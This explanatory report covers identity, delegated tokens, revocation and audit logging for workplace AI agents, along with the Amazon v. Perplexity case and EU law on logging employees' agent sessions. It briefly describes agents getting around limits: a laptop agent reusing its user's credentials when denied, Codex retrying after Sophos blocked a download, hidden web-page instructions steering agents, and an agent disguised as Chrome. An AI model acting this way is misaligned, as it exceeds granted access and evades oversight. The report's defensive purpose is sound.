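Giving the agent a more specific identity also makes the employee easier to track. If her agent uses the same identifier at ten services, anyone who can combine the services' logs can follow her work across them. South suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as permission to see medical data, without revealing who it is. These methods are still difficult to combine with existing identity standards. More simply, the company's authorization server can give the agent a different identifier at each service and keep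 the list that links them.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

The sales agent might ask a second agent to extract figures from the spreadsheets. The token-exchange standard can record this by placing one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "employee-204",
"act": { "sub": "spreadsheet-agent-3",
         "act": { "sub": "sales-agent-17" } }
```

The outer actor makes the request, and the inner actor gave it the work. The employee remains the subject throughout, so an investigator can follow the chain from the file back to her.

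Under the standard, however, services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and the token lists earlier actors only for information. A service that follows this rule can log that an unfamiliar agent was involved earlier, but it can't refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server has to make that decision before it issues the token. For chains that cross company boundaries, South sets the higher goal of letting the last service verify the entire path cryptographically. That is harder because no single server knows all the agents.

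Permissions should narrow at each step. If P₀ is what the employee may do, P₁ what the sales agent may do for her, and P₂ what the spreadsheet agent may do, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

For example, the employee may be able to open 5,000 files, while the sales agent can open only 12 and the spreadsheet agent only 3. A mistake by the spreadsheet agent could then expose at most 3 files. This works only if the service offers permissions this narrow. If its smallest permission is "read all files", both agents get access to all 5,000.

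With token exchange, the agent has to contact the authorization server for each narrower token, which takes time but lets the company apply its policy at every step. South describes two other token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, in which the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. These are faster, but the company may not know that a restricted copy exists and so may have trouble canceling it.

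### Short lifetimes and revocation

When a responder revokes the sales agent's grant, the employee stays signed in and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to the agent. But many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the server has revoked it. A token the agent already holds can keep working at those services until it expires.

Short lifetimes limit this delay. With ten-minute tokens, a revoked agent can continue for at most ten minutes, or five on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. A company with 4,000 agents working eight hours a day would need

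4,000 × 48 = 192,000

new tokens a day, or about seven per second. An authorization server can probably handle that load, but every agent would stop within ten minutes if the server failed.

An agent making five calls a second could still make 3,000 calls before a ten-minute token expired. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A limit of 50 would stop the same agent after ten seconds. The services would need to count the calls, and to share that count if the token works at several of them. A legitimate task that required 51 calls would also stop until the agent obtained another token.

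South describes revocation across a chain of agents as largely unsolved. The company may cancel the sales agent's access while the spreadsheet agent still holds its own token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider notify other services of such events almost immediately, and a newer protocol lets the provider order a service to end an account's session. Both work only if the services receive these messages and act on them, so a company should test them with a harmless agent before relying on them in an emergency.

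### What a shared service account lacks

The surveys found that many companies put several agents on one service account. This is easier to set up than delegation and avoids giving an agent an employee's password. It also keeps the agents' actions separate from the employee's, but the account name alone doesn't show which agent acted.

| | Employee's own credential | Shared service account | Delegated token |
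|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The employee | The account | The employee and the agent |
| Permissions | Everything the employee may do | Often everything that any of its agents needs | Part of what the employee may do |
| Effect of stopping one agent | May sign the employee out | Stops every agent on the account | Stops that agent |
| When the employee leaves | Access ends if the company revokes every session and key | Access continues | Access ends if the services learn that the grant has ended |

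A shared account can also give an employee access she should not have. Suppose the account can read salary files because an HR agent needs them. If the sales agent uses the same account, it can open those files for an employee who can't open them herself.

A service account is still reasonable for an agent that doesn't work for any particular person, such as one that checks stock levels every night. Such an agent should have its own account and a named owner. South considers these accounts, with added details about the agent, the most likely near-term pattern in companies. Some agents switch between working on their own and acting for a user, so they will need both arrangements.

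Agents in group chats don't fit either model well. If five people share a channel with an agent, its answers could reveal the contents of a file that only one of them may open. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, so this agent could open only files that all five may open. But according to the white paper, no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions, so the company would have to build that check itself.

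### Registering thousands of agents

Before an authorization server can put an agent's name in a token, someone has to register the agent. South reported in October 2025 that identity vendors had begun to offer products for this, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and an equivalent from Okta. These products aim to let companies discover, approve and audit agents much as they manage employees' accounts. But the products worked together only to a limited extent, so an agent well documented in one might be unknown to a service that relied on another.

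A draft extension to SCIM, the standard many companies use to create and remove accounts automatically, adds a record type for agents that lists their attributes, owners and group memberships. A company could use it to create an agent's accounts at several services at once and later remove them the same way. Another proposal, OpenID Connect for Agents, would define how an agent states its identity and capabilities.

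Registration takes time. If 2,000 employees have two agents each and every registration takes 15 minutes, including a check of the requested permissions, the work comes to

4,000 × 15 minutes = 1,000 hours.

Automatic registration avoids most of this, but it can defeat the purpose of giving agents their own identity. The Model Context Protocol originally relied on a method that lets any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organization. The log then contains an identifier for each client, but nobody knows who is responsible for it. Under one proposed alternative, the developer publishes a description of the program at a web address, and the server fetches and checks it. This at least connects the agent to whoever controls the address.

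SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying software, can make it easier to give agents on a company's own servers their own identities. It automatically gives each program a short-lived cryptographic identity, so nobody has to put an API key in a configuration file. The method depends on the company controlling the machines, so a supplier who can't inspect them has less reason to trust the identity.

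### Where the agent's name gets lost

A service may accept a correct token, read "sub" to check the employee's permissions, and ignore "act", which identifies the agent. Its log entry will then look the same as it did before the agent had its own identity. A planned test with a harmless file would reveal this.

The name can also disappear between services. The MCP standard covers how an agent proves its identity to an MCP server, but doesn't yet fully cover how that server proves its identity to an application such as Salesforce or GitHub. South says developers often build their own solutions. If the MCP server uses one API key for everyone, the application's log will show only the account behind that key.

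South recommends gateways for older applications because they can exchange a detailed agent token for the simple API key that the application expects. The agent can then use the application, but the application still can't record who made the request. The gateway therefore has to log both the user's name and the agent's, and the security team has to keep that log for as long as it keeps the application's.

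Agents on an employee's laptop are a harder problem. Even if the company gives such an agent a separate token, the agent may be able to read her browser cookies and API keys because it runs under her laptop account. If its own token doesn't permit an action, it might find one of her credentials and try again. Coding agents try other methods when something fails, as Codex did when Sophos' software blocked its download.

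An entry with the agent's name is therefore good evidence that the agent acted, but an entry without it is weak evidence that the employee did. To make entries without the agent's name more reliable, the company has to keep the employee's credentials away from the agent. It can run the agent under a separate account on the laptop, in a container (an isolated environment with its own files), or on another machine. Each option is less convenient, because people often want the agent to work with the files and tools they already have open.

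### Repeated approvals and retired agents

Narrow permissions lead to more approval requests. If an agent makes 300 calls a day and 5% of them need something the employee has not yet approved, she gets 15 requests a day. Answering them takes only two and a half minutes at ten seconds each. But if she should refuse one request in 1,000, that request will come about once every 67 working days, and by then she will probably be used to clicking "approve". South calls this consent fatigue and warns that it reduces security.

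Some approval requests also arrive after the employee has stopped working. A standard called CIBA lets the agent's software send the request to her phone and continue with other parts of the task while it waits. The message can describe the action, which helps if she started the task the day before. CIBA doesn't reduce the number of decisions she has to make.

To reduce that number, an administrator can set limits in advance, such as a budget or a class of data, and the system can ask the employee only about unusual actions. South also describes software that translates a request such as "book my travel" into specific permissions. The employee then doesn't have to read a technical list, but a mistranslation could give the agent more access than she intended. Showing her the two or three most consequential permissions in plain words would be a sensible check.

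Retiring an agent requires more than canceling its tokens. Suppose a colleague shared a folder with the sales agent's account. The folder's access list still includes the agent after its tokens expire, and if somebody later reactivates the agent, it can open the folder again. South therefore distinguishes revocation, which ends current access, from deprovisioning, which removes the identity and everything attached to it. In an enterprise, deprovisioning means deleting the agent from the central identity system, notifying every connected service, clearing access lists, and transferring any files the agent owned.

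The company should keep the agent's old log entries and a record of who owned it. Otherwise, an investigator who finds "sales-agent-17" in an entry from March may be unable to learn what that agent was. The company should also never reuse an agent's identifier, because entries from two different agents would then seem to come from the same one.

### Signed web requests

These tokens don't help much when an agent clicks through a website in the employee's browser. The site receives her session cookie and needs no other credential. The browser also sends a "user-agent string" identifying itself, but its maker can put any text there.

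Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would give websites better evidence of an agent's identity. The company that operates the agent publishes a public key and holds the matching private key, which the agent's software uses to sign parts of each request. The website checks the signature with the public key. Another program can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. South calls this a passport for agents. The infrastructure companies Browserbase, Cloudflare and Vercel have collaborated on Web Bot Auth.

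The signature doesn't depend on the network address, so a service that checked signatures could exempt only the approved agent from its alarms, instead of a cloud provider's whole network.

A signature identifies the platform that operates the agent, but it doesn't show what the employee told the agent to do or whether she approved the action. If the request also includes her session cookie, the site can record both the platform and the user, similar to the two names in a delegated token. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign its requests.

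Signing is harder in a browser that a person and an agent share, because the browser would have to sign the agent's requests but not the person's, even in the same tab. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone could extract it and sign other traffic. The vendor could instead keep the key on its servers and sign from there, which would be slower, or issue a separate key to each installation, which would make individual users easier to track.

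Even a perfect signature helps a security team only if the website logs it. The website's operator may also use the signature for other purposes, such as blocking the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Blocking is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and allow them only into the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identified itself would thus be easy for Amazon to block from the rest of the site. Perplexity declined to use an identifying user-agent string, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

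In a letter on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store unless the companies reached terms, but later stopped honoring the agreement. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon said that Perplexity's Comet browser presented its agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome. Amazon argued that it needs to know when an agent is in a customer's account, partly because hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent act against the customer's interests.

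Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The blog Educated Guesswork, whose author used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also defends Comet's user-agent string. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognize, so smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave also present themselves as Chrome much of the time. The author worries that if sites can use their terms to dictate visitors' software, they could also forbid ad blockers. This is a serious objection to letting sites refuse any software they dislike, but it is less convincing against identification itself, because a site could record that an agent was present and still let it in.

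A district court ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, finding that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

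Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court's reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, with the help of a tool, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right.

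Amazon's lawyer had argued at the hearing that the user could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if the connection to Perplexity were cut. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would then work without the connection. But it also points out that a vendor could send the browser commands unrelated to the user's request, and the traffic would still come from her computer. The court left such cases open, saying the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose vendor communicates directly with the website.

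The ruling covered only the two anti-hacking laws, at a preliminary stage, and did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) and asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might now have claims against them instead. Similarly, if an employee sends an agent into a supplier's website under the company's account, the company itself may have broken the supplier's terms.

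Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that server evidence contradicts. If that statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could undermine the ruling's factual basis. The contract claim could lead to a more direct answer on whether agents must identify themselves, because Amazon's terms require it, but an answer based on those terms would not automatically apply to other websites.

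The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

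Amazon evidently recognized Muse without its cooperation, so a large website can detect at least some agents that don't identify themselves. A company whose employees use browser agents can't count on every service to detect them or to share what it detects. When the company buys a service, it can ask for a contract term that lets approved agents identify themselves without being blocked and requires the service to record their names in the customer's audit log. Until a service offers that, employees' agents should use its programming interface where there is one, because the log can then at least record the application.

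## European law on logging what employees and their agents do

A log entry that names an agent and the employee it works for is personal data about that employee under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A session transcript is more personal because it contains the employee's own words. European law requires companies to keep enough records to protect the data they hold, but it forbids them from monitoring staff more closely than necessary.

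### Security and breach notification

Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate technical and organizational measures. The German trade journal Datenschutz PRAXIS (2026) explains that a company decides what is appropriate by weighing the risk to people, the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. Security doesn't have to be perfect, but the company has to repeat the assessment when attacks change. The journal counts AI systems that read email or start workflows as a new point of attack. A company that last reviewed its logging before it had agents should therefore review it again.

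Article 32 doesn't mention logs, but a company can hardly show that it protects payroll data if it can't find out which software opened the payroll file. Logs also help it report breaches, as Article 33 requires. If an agent posts a table of salaries in a channel that 300 people can read, the company has 72 hours to tell the regulator what happened and roughly how many people it affects, unless the risk to the people in the table is low.

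The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. The EU's data protection authorities define awareness in their guidelines as reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. A company that notices a breach after three weeks hasn't necessarily missed the deadline, but the regulator may ask whether such a delay is compatible with Article 32. If nobody can tell from the logs which files the agent opened, the company may have to treat everything the agent could access as exposed.

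### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act has explicit logging rules, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Each is responsible only for the logs it controls, and data protection law can require a different period.

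Most office agents fall outside these rules, which apply mainly according to a system's purpose. Euronews (2025) lists analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of covered uses. Annex III of the Act also covers AI that helps decide on promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks according to people's behavior, or monitors and evaluates workers. An agent that summarizes sales figures does none of this. If a company uses the same agent to rank job applicants, the rules may well apply, and the company can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

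The AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three logging articles. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Until then, a company's duty to log what its agents do comes mostly from the GDPR.

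Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help people recognize risks and monitor how the system operates, but it specifies the log's contents in detail only for certain biometric systems. Action metadata could probably meet the general standard. If the system automatically generates full transcripts, however, the six-month minimum would presumably cover them too, making the 30-day retention period that some Claude customers choose too short.

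### Limits on collecting and keeping logs

A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent rarely qualifies, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Most companies rely instead on their "legitimate interests". The GDPR's preamble lists network security as one, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate, and the employee's interests can still outweigh the company's.

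The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs. The most relevant recent guidance is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* reports that the AEPD wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, and adds that keeping a lot of data "just in case" can conflict with minimization. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* concludes from the same guidance that good logs can show where personal data came from and how an agent used it, if they are designed to. The guidance thus supports logging for a defined purpose, but offers little support for saving everything and deciding later how to use it.

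A company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people. EU guidelines list nine signs of high risk and say that two are usually enough to require an assessment. Systematic monitoring of employees already has two of these signs, because the monitoring is systematic and employees are in a weaker position than their employer.

Employers must also tell employees about the logging. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* notes that the AEPD extends the duty to inform beyond the people whose data an agent processes to those who use it, typically employees. Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

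The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, recommended in 2021 that companies generally keep security logs for six months to a year. That advice covers records of who did what in a system, so it only weakly supports keeping conversations that long.

According to Inside Privacy, people's rights to access, correct and erase their data can extend to an agent's memory and logs. A colleague whose illness an employee mentioned in a prompt may have these rights too. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people can generally learn when and why staff consulted their data, but not usually which employees did so. A company that opens transcripts should therefore record the date and reason each time.

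### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a say in introducing and using technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court has long held that a device need only be suitable for monitoring, although the wording suggests that the employer must intend to monitor. A log with an employee's name and the times of her agent's actions is suitable, even if the security team only wants to catch intruders.

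The company therefore needs the council's agreement before it turns on such a log. If the two can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can bring in an expert at the company's expense when it has to assess AI. This takes time and money, but it gives the company a written agreement on who may read the logs and for what. DSK's *KI und Datenschutz*, guidance on AI from Germany's data protection authorities, has a section on involving staff representatives.

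In January 2024 the Hamburg Labor Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop the use of ChatGPT at one company, partly because employees used their own accounts and the employer had no access to what they typed. That reasoning would not help a company whose enterprise account lets it retrieve every session. An agreement with the works council doesn't settle the privacy question, because the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that such agreements must themselves comply with the GDPR.

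### The tests in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

*Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the leading European ruling on employers reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages from 5 to 13 July 2007. On the last day it asked him to explain his personal use of the internet, and he replied that he had used the account only for work. The company then confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

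A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, no violation of the employee's rights. The Grand Chamber disagreed, holding by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence because its courts had not properly weighed them against the company's interests. It named six factors that national courts should consider.

| Factor | What happened in Romania | What it means for agent transcripts |
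|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company warned of monitoring, but apparently not that it might read messages | Tell employees beforehand that the company stores prompts and replies |
| Extent | It recorded all his messages in real time | Limit the sessions, the period and the number of readers |
| Reasons | The courts named only theoretical risks | Give a specific reason, and a stronger one for reading text |
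| Milder means | The courts hardly considered any | Check whether metadata would answer the question |
| Consequences | He lost his job | Don't use security records to rate performance |
| Safeguards | Nobody established when the company first read the messages | Require approval and record each opening |

The third factor is awkward for security teams because the Grand Chamber rejected as theoretical the same reasons many companies would give for logging their agents. One Romanian court had justified the monitoring by the danger of damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and leaked trade secrets, but nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of these risks. A company can answer this objection more easily if it opens a transcript because of a particular event, such as an agent's access to a salary file.

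The ruling doesn't forbid monitoring. The court accepted that an employer has a legitimate interest in checking that staff do their work properly, and it treated watching the flow of messages as less intrusive than reading them. But it held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so an employee would normally rely on these tests in a national court. Bărbulescu received €1,365 for costs and no damages.

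In March 2024, France's highest civil court held that an employer could not base a dismissal on private messages sent through work email, because the messages had no effect on the employee's job, according to the CNIL's *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025), a digest of case law and decisions. Similarly, if an employee asks her agent to help with a letter about her divorce, an investigator who finds it while looking for a leaked file should leave it alone.

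### The CNIL's fine of December 2024

On 19 December 2024 the CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 for monitoring its staff excessively. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that software on employees' computers recorded each time they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. Employees who didn't make up that time faced pay cuts. The software also took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes, or 28 to 140 per computer over a seven-hour day. Two cameras continuously recorded images and sound in work and break areas.

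The software ran on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022, according to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025). Botchorichvili explains in *France* that the CNIL withheld the company's name because the company was small and few people were affected, but published the decision as a warning to others.

The CNIL found five kinds of breach. The company had collected too much data, had no legal basis for the time tracking and screenshots, had told employees about the software only orally, and had skipped the impact assessment. Several people also shared the administrator account that gave access to the tracking data, so nobody could tell who had looked at it. Shared service accounts create the same attribution problem for agents.

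Transcripts are reasonably comparable to screenshots because both can capture personal email, chat messages and passwords. In its digest, the CNIL objects to regular screenshots partly for that reason. It also treats permanent automated surveillance of staff as excessive except in justified, exceptional cases. But the real estate company was measuring working time, and a security purpose might justify more monitoring, so the decision doesn't settle how the CNIL would judge agent logs.

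Courts may also be more lenient than the regulator. The CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its tracking of workers. On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time tracking lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The CNIL still penalizes employers, though much of this enforcement concerns cameras. Its *Sanctions and corrective measures* reports penalties against 16 organizations in 2025 for video surveillance of employees.

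### One company, three ways to log

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees in Munich and Paris who each run five agent sessions per working day. One employee's agent opens a salary file and posts some of its figures in a channel with many members. What the company can find out depends on which of three logging designs it has chosen.

| | Action metadata only | Transcripts opened for investigations | Continuous reading |
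|---|---|---|---|
| What an investigator can learn | Which agent opened the file and posted in the channel, and when | Also what the employee asked for and what the agent did with the request | The same, possibly before anyone complains |
| What the employee loses | Some privacy about her working habits | Control over a stored copy of her words | Any expectation that her sessions stay unread |
| Hardest legal question | Is this enough security for the data at stake? | May the company store everyone's text to read a small part of it? | Can any purpose justify constant reading? |

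If the company logged only metadata, the investigator would have to ask the employee whether she requested the salary figures. Such logging is probably adequate under Article 32 for a sales agent. It is less clearly adequate for an agent that handles payroll or medical records every day, because the company may be unable to explain a disclosure well enough to prevent another.

Even the metadata from an agent that makes 300 calls a day can show roughly when its user starts work, takes breaks and goes home. A manager could turn this into something close to the French company's inactivity tracker. The CNIL's security guide gives counting working hours from security logs as an example of misuse, so the works agreement should rule it out.

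If the company stores transcripts but opens them only for investigations, people read very few of them. Forty investigations a year with five transcripts each come to 200 out of 2.5 million, or one in 12,500. But under the GDPR, storing text counts as processing even if nobody reads it, so the company must also justify storing the other 2,499,800. The warning about "just in case" retention applies to those transcripts.

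A short retention period makes that easier. At 10,000 transcripts per working day, Anthropic's default of six years would accumulate about 15 million transcripts, while a 90-day period would keep about 620,000. The company could keep transcripts longer for open cases and base the normal period on its own records of how late it usually discovers incidents. Requiring a second person to approve each opening of a transcript, and forbidding searches for unrelated misconduct, would address several of the Bărbulescu factors.

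Continuous reading would normally mean that software reads every transcript and passes suspicious ones to an analyst. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts will open

10,000 × 0.01 × 250 = 25,000

harmless sessions a year, an average of 12.5 per employee. That is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's position on permanent surveillance, or with the Bărbulescu question about milder means, when the company could open transcripts only after an event. The software might itself become a high-risk system under the AI Act if the company intends it to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. A program that looks only for exposed passwords and hostile instructions has a better case for staying outside that category than one that sends managers a risk score for each employee.

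### How much the text adds

Security teams have a good argument for keeping content, because it can explain activity that other records leave ambiguous, as on the Mac that Elastic examined. It may also be the only record of hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Content can protect the employee too. If the log shows her agent posting salaries, her prompt may be the best evidence that she asked only for a sales summary.

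Many dangerous actions are visible from metadata alone, especially if a gateway has labeled them by task. The investigator can then ask the employee about them. The UK's data protection regulator recommends a similar order in an example that Lewis Silkin relays. Rather than use webcams to see whether remote staff are at work, an employer can check when they logged in and let them explain any discrepancies. Another advantage of not storing transcripts is that an intruder can't steal them or any passwords they contain.

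Having software read every prompt could reduce what the company sees, because employees who know about it have a reason to switch to personal accounts. According to Linklaters, the AEPD warns that easy-to-use platforms already tempt staff to build their own agents outside the company's controls.

Metadata seems enough for most office agents. Storing transcripts, with short retention and strict access, is easier to defend for agents that regularly handle payroll, health or customer records, because the possible harm is greater and the company has a specific reason to keep them. Reading transcripts continuously is more reasonable when an agent works under its own service account, such as one that checks stock every night, since its transcripts contain little of any employee's writing. The company can test its choice by counting how often opening a transcript changed the conclusion investigators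 had reached from metadata. If transcripts seldom change the conclusion, the case for storing them is weak.

### New York's notice law

New York requires much less. Since May 2022, section 52-c of the state's Civil Rights Law has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgment and post a notice where staff can see it. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The law doesn't require the employer to show that the monitoring is necessary or that milder means would fail. One properly worded notice could satisfy this statute for all three designs, though other American laws, such as those on wiretapping, may still apply. In Munich, the company would need the works council's agreement even for the metadata.
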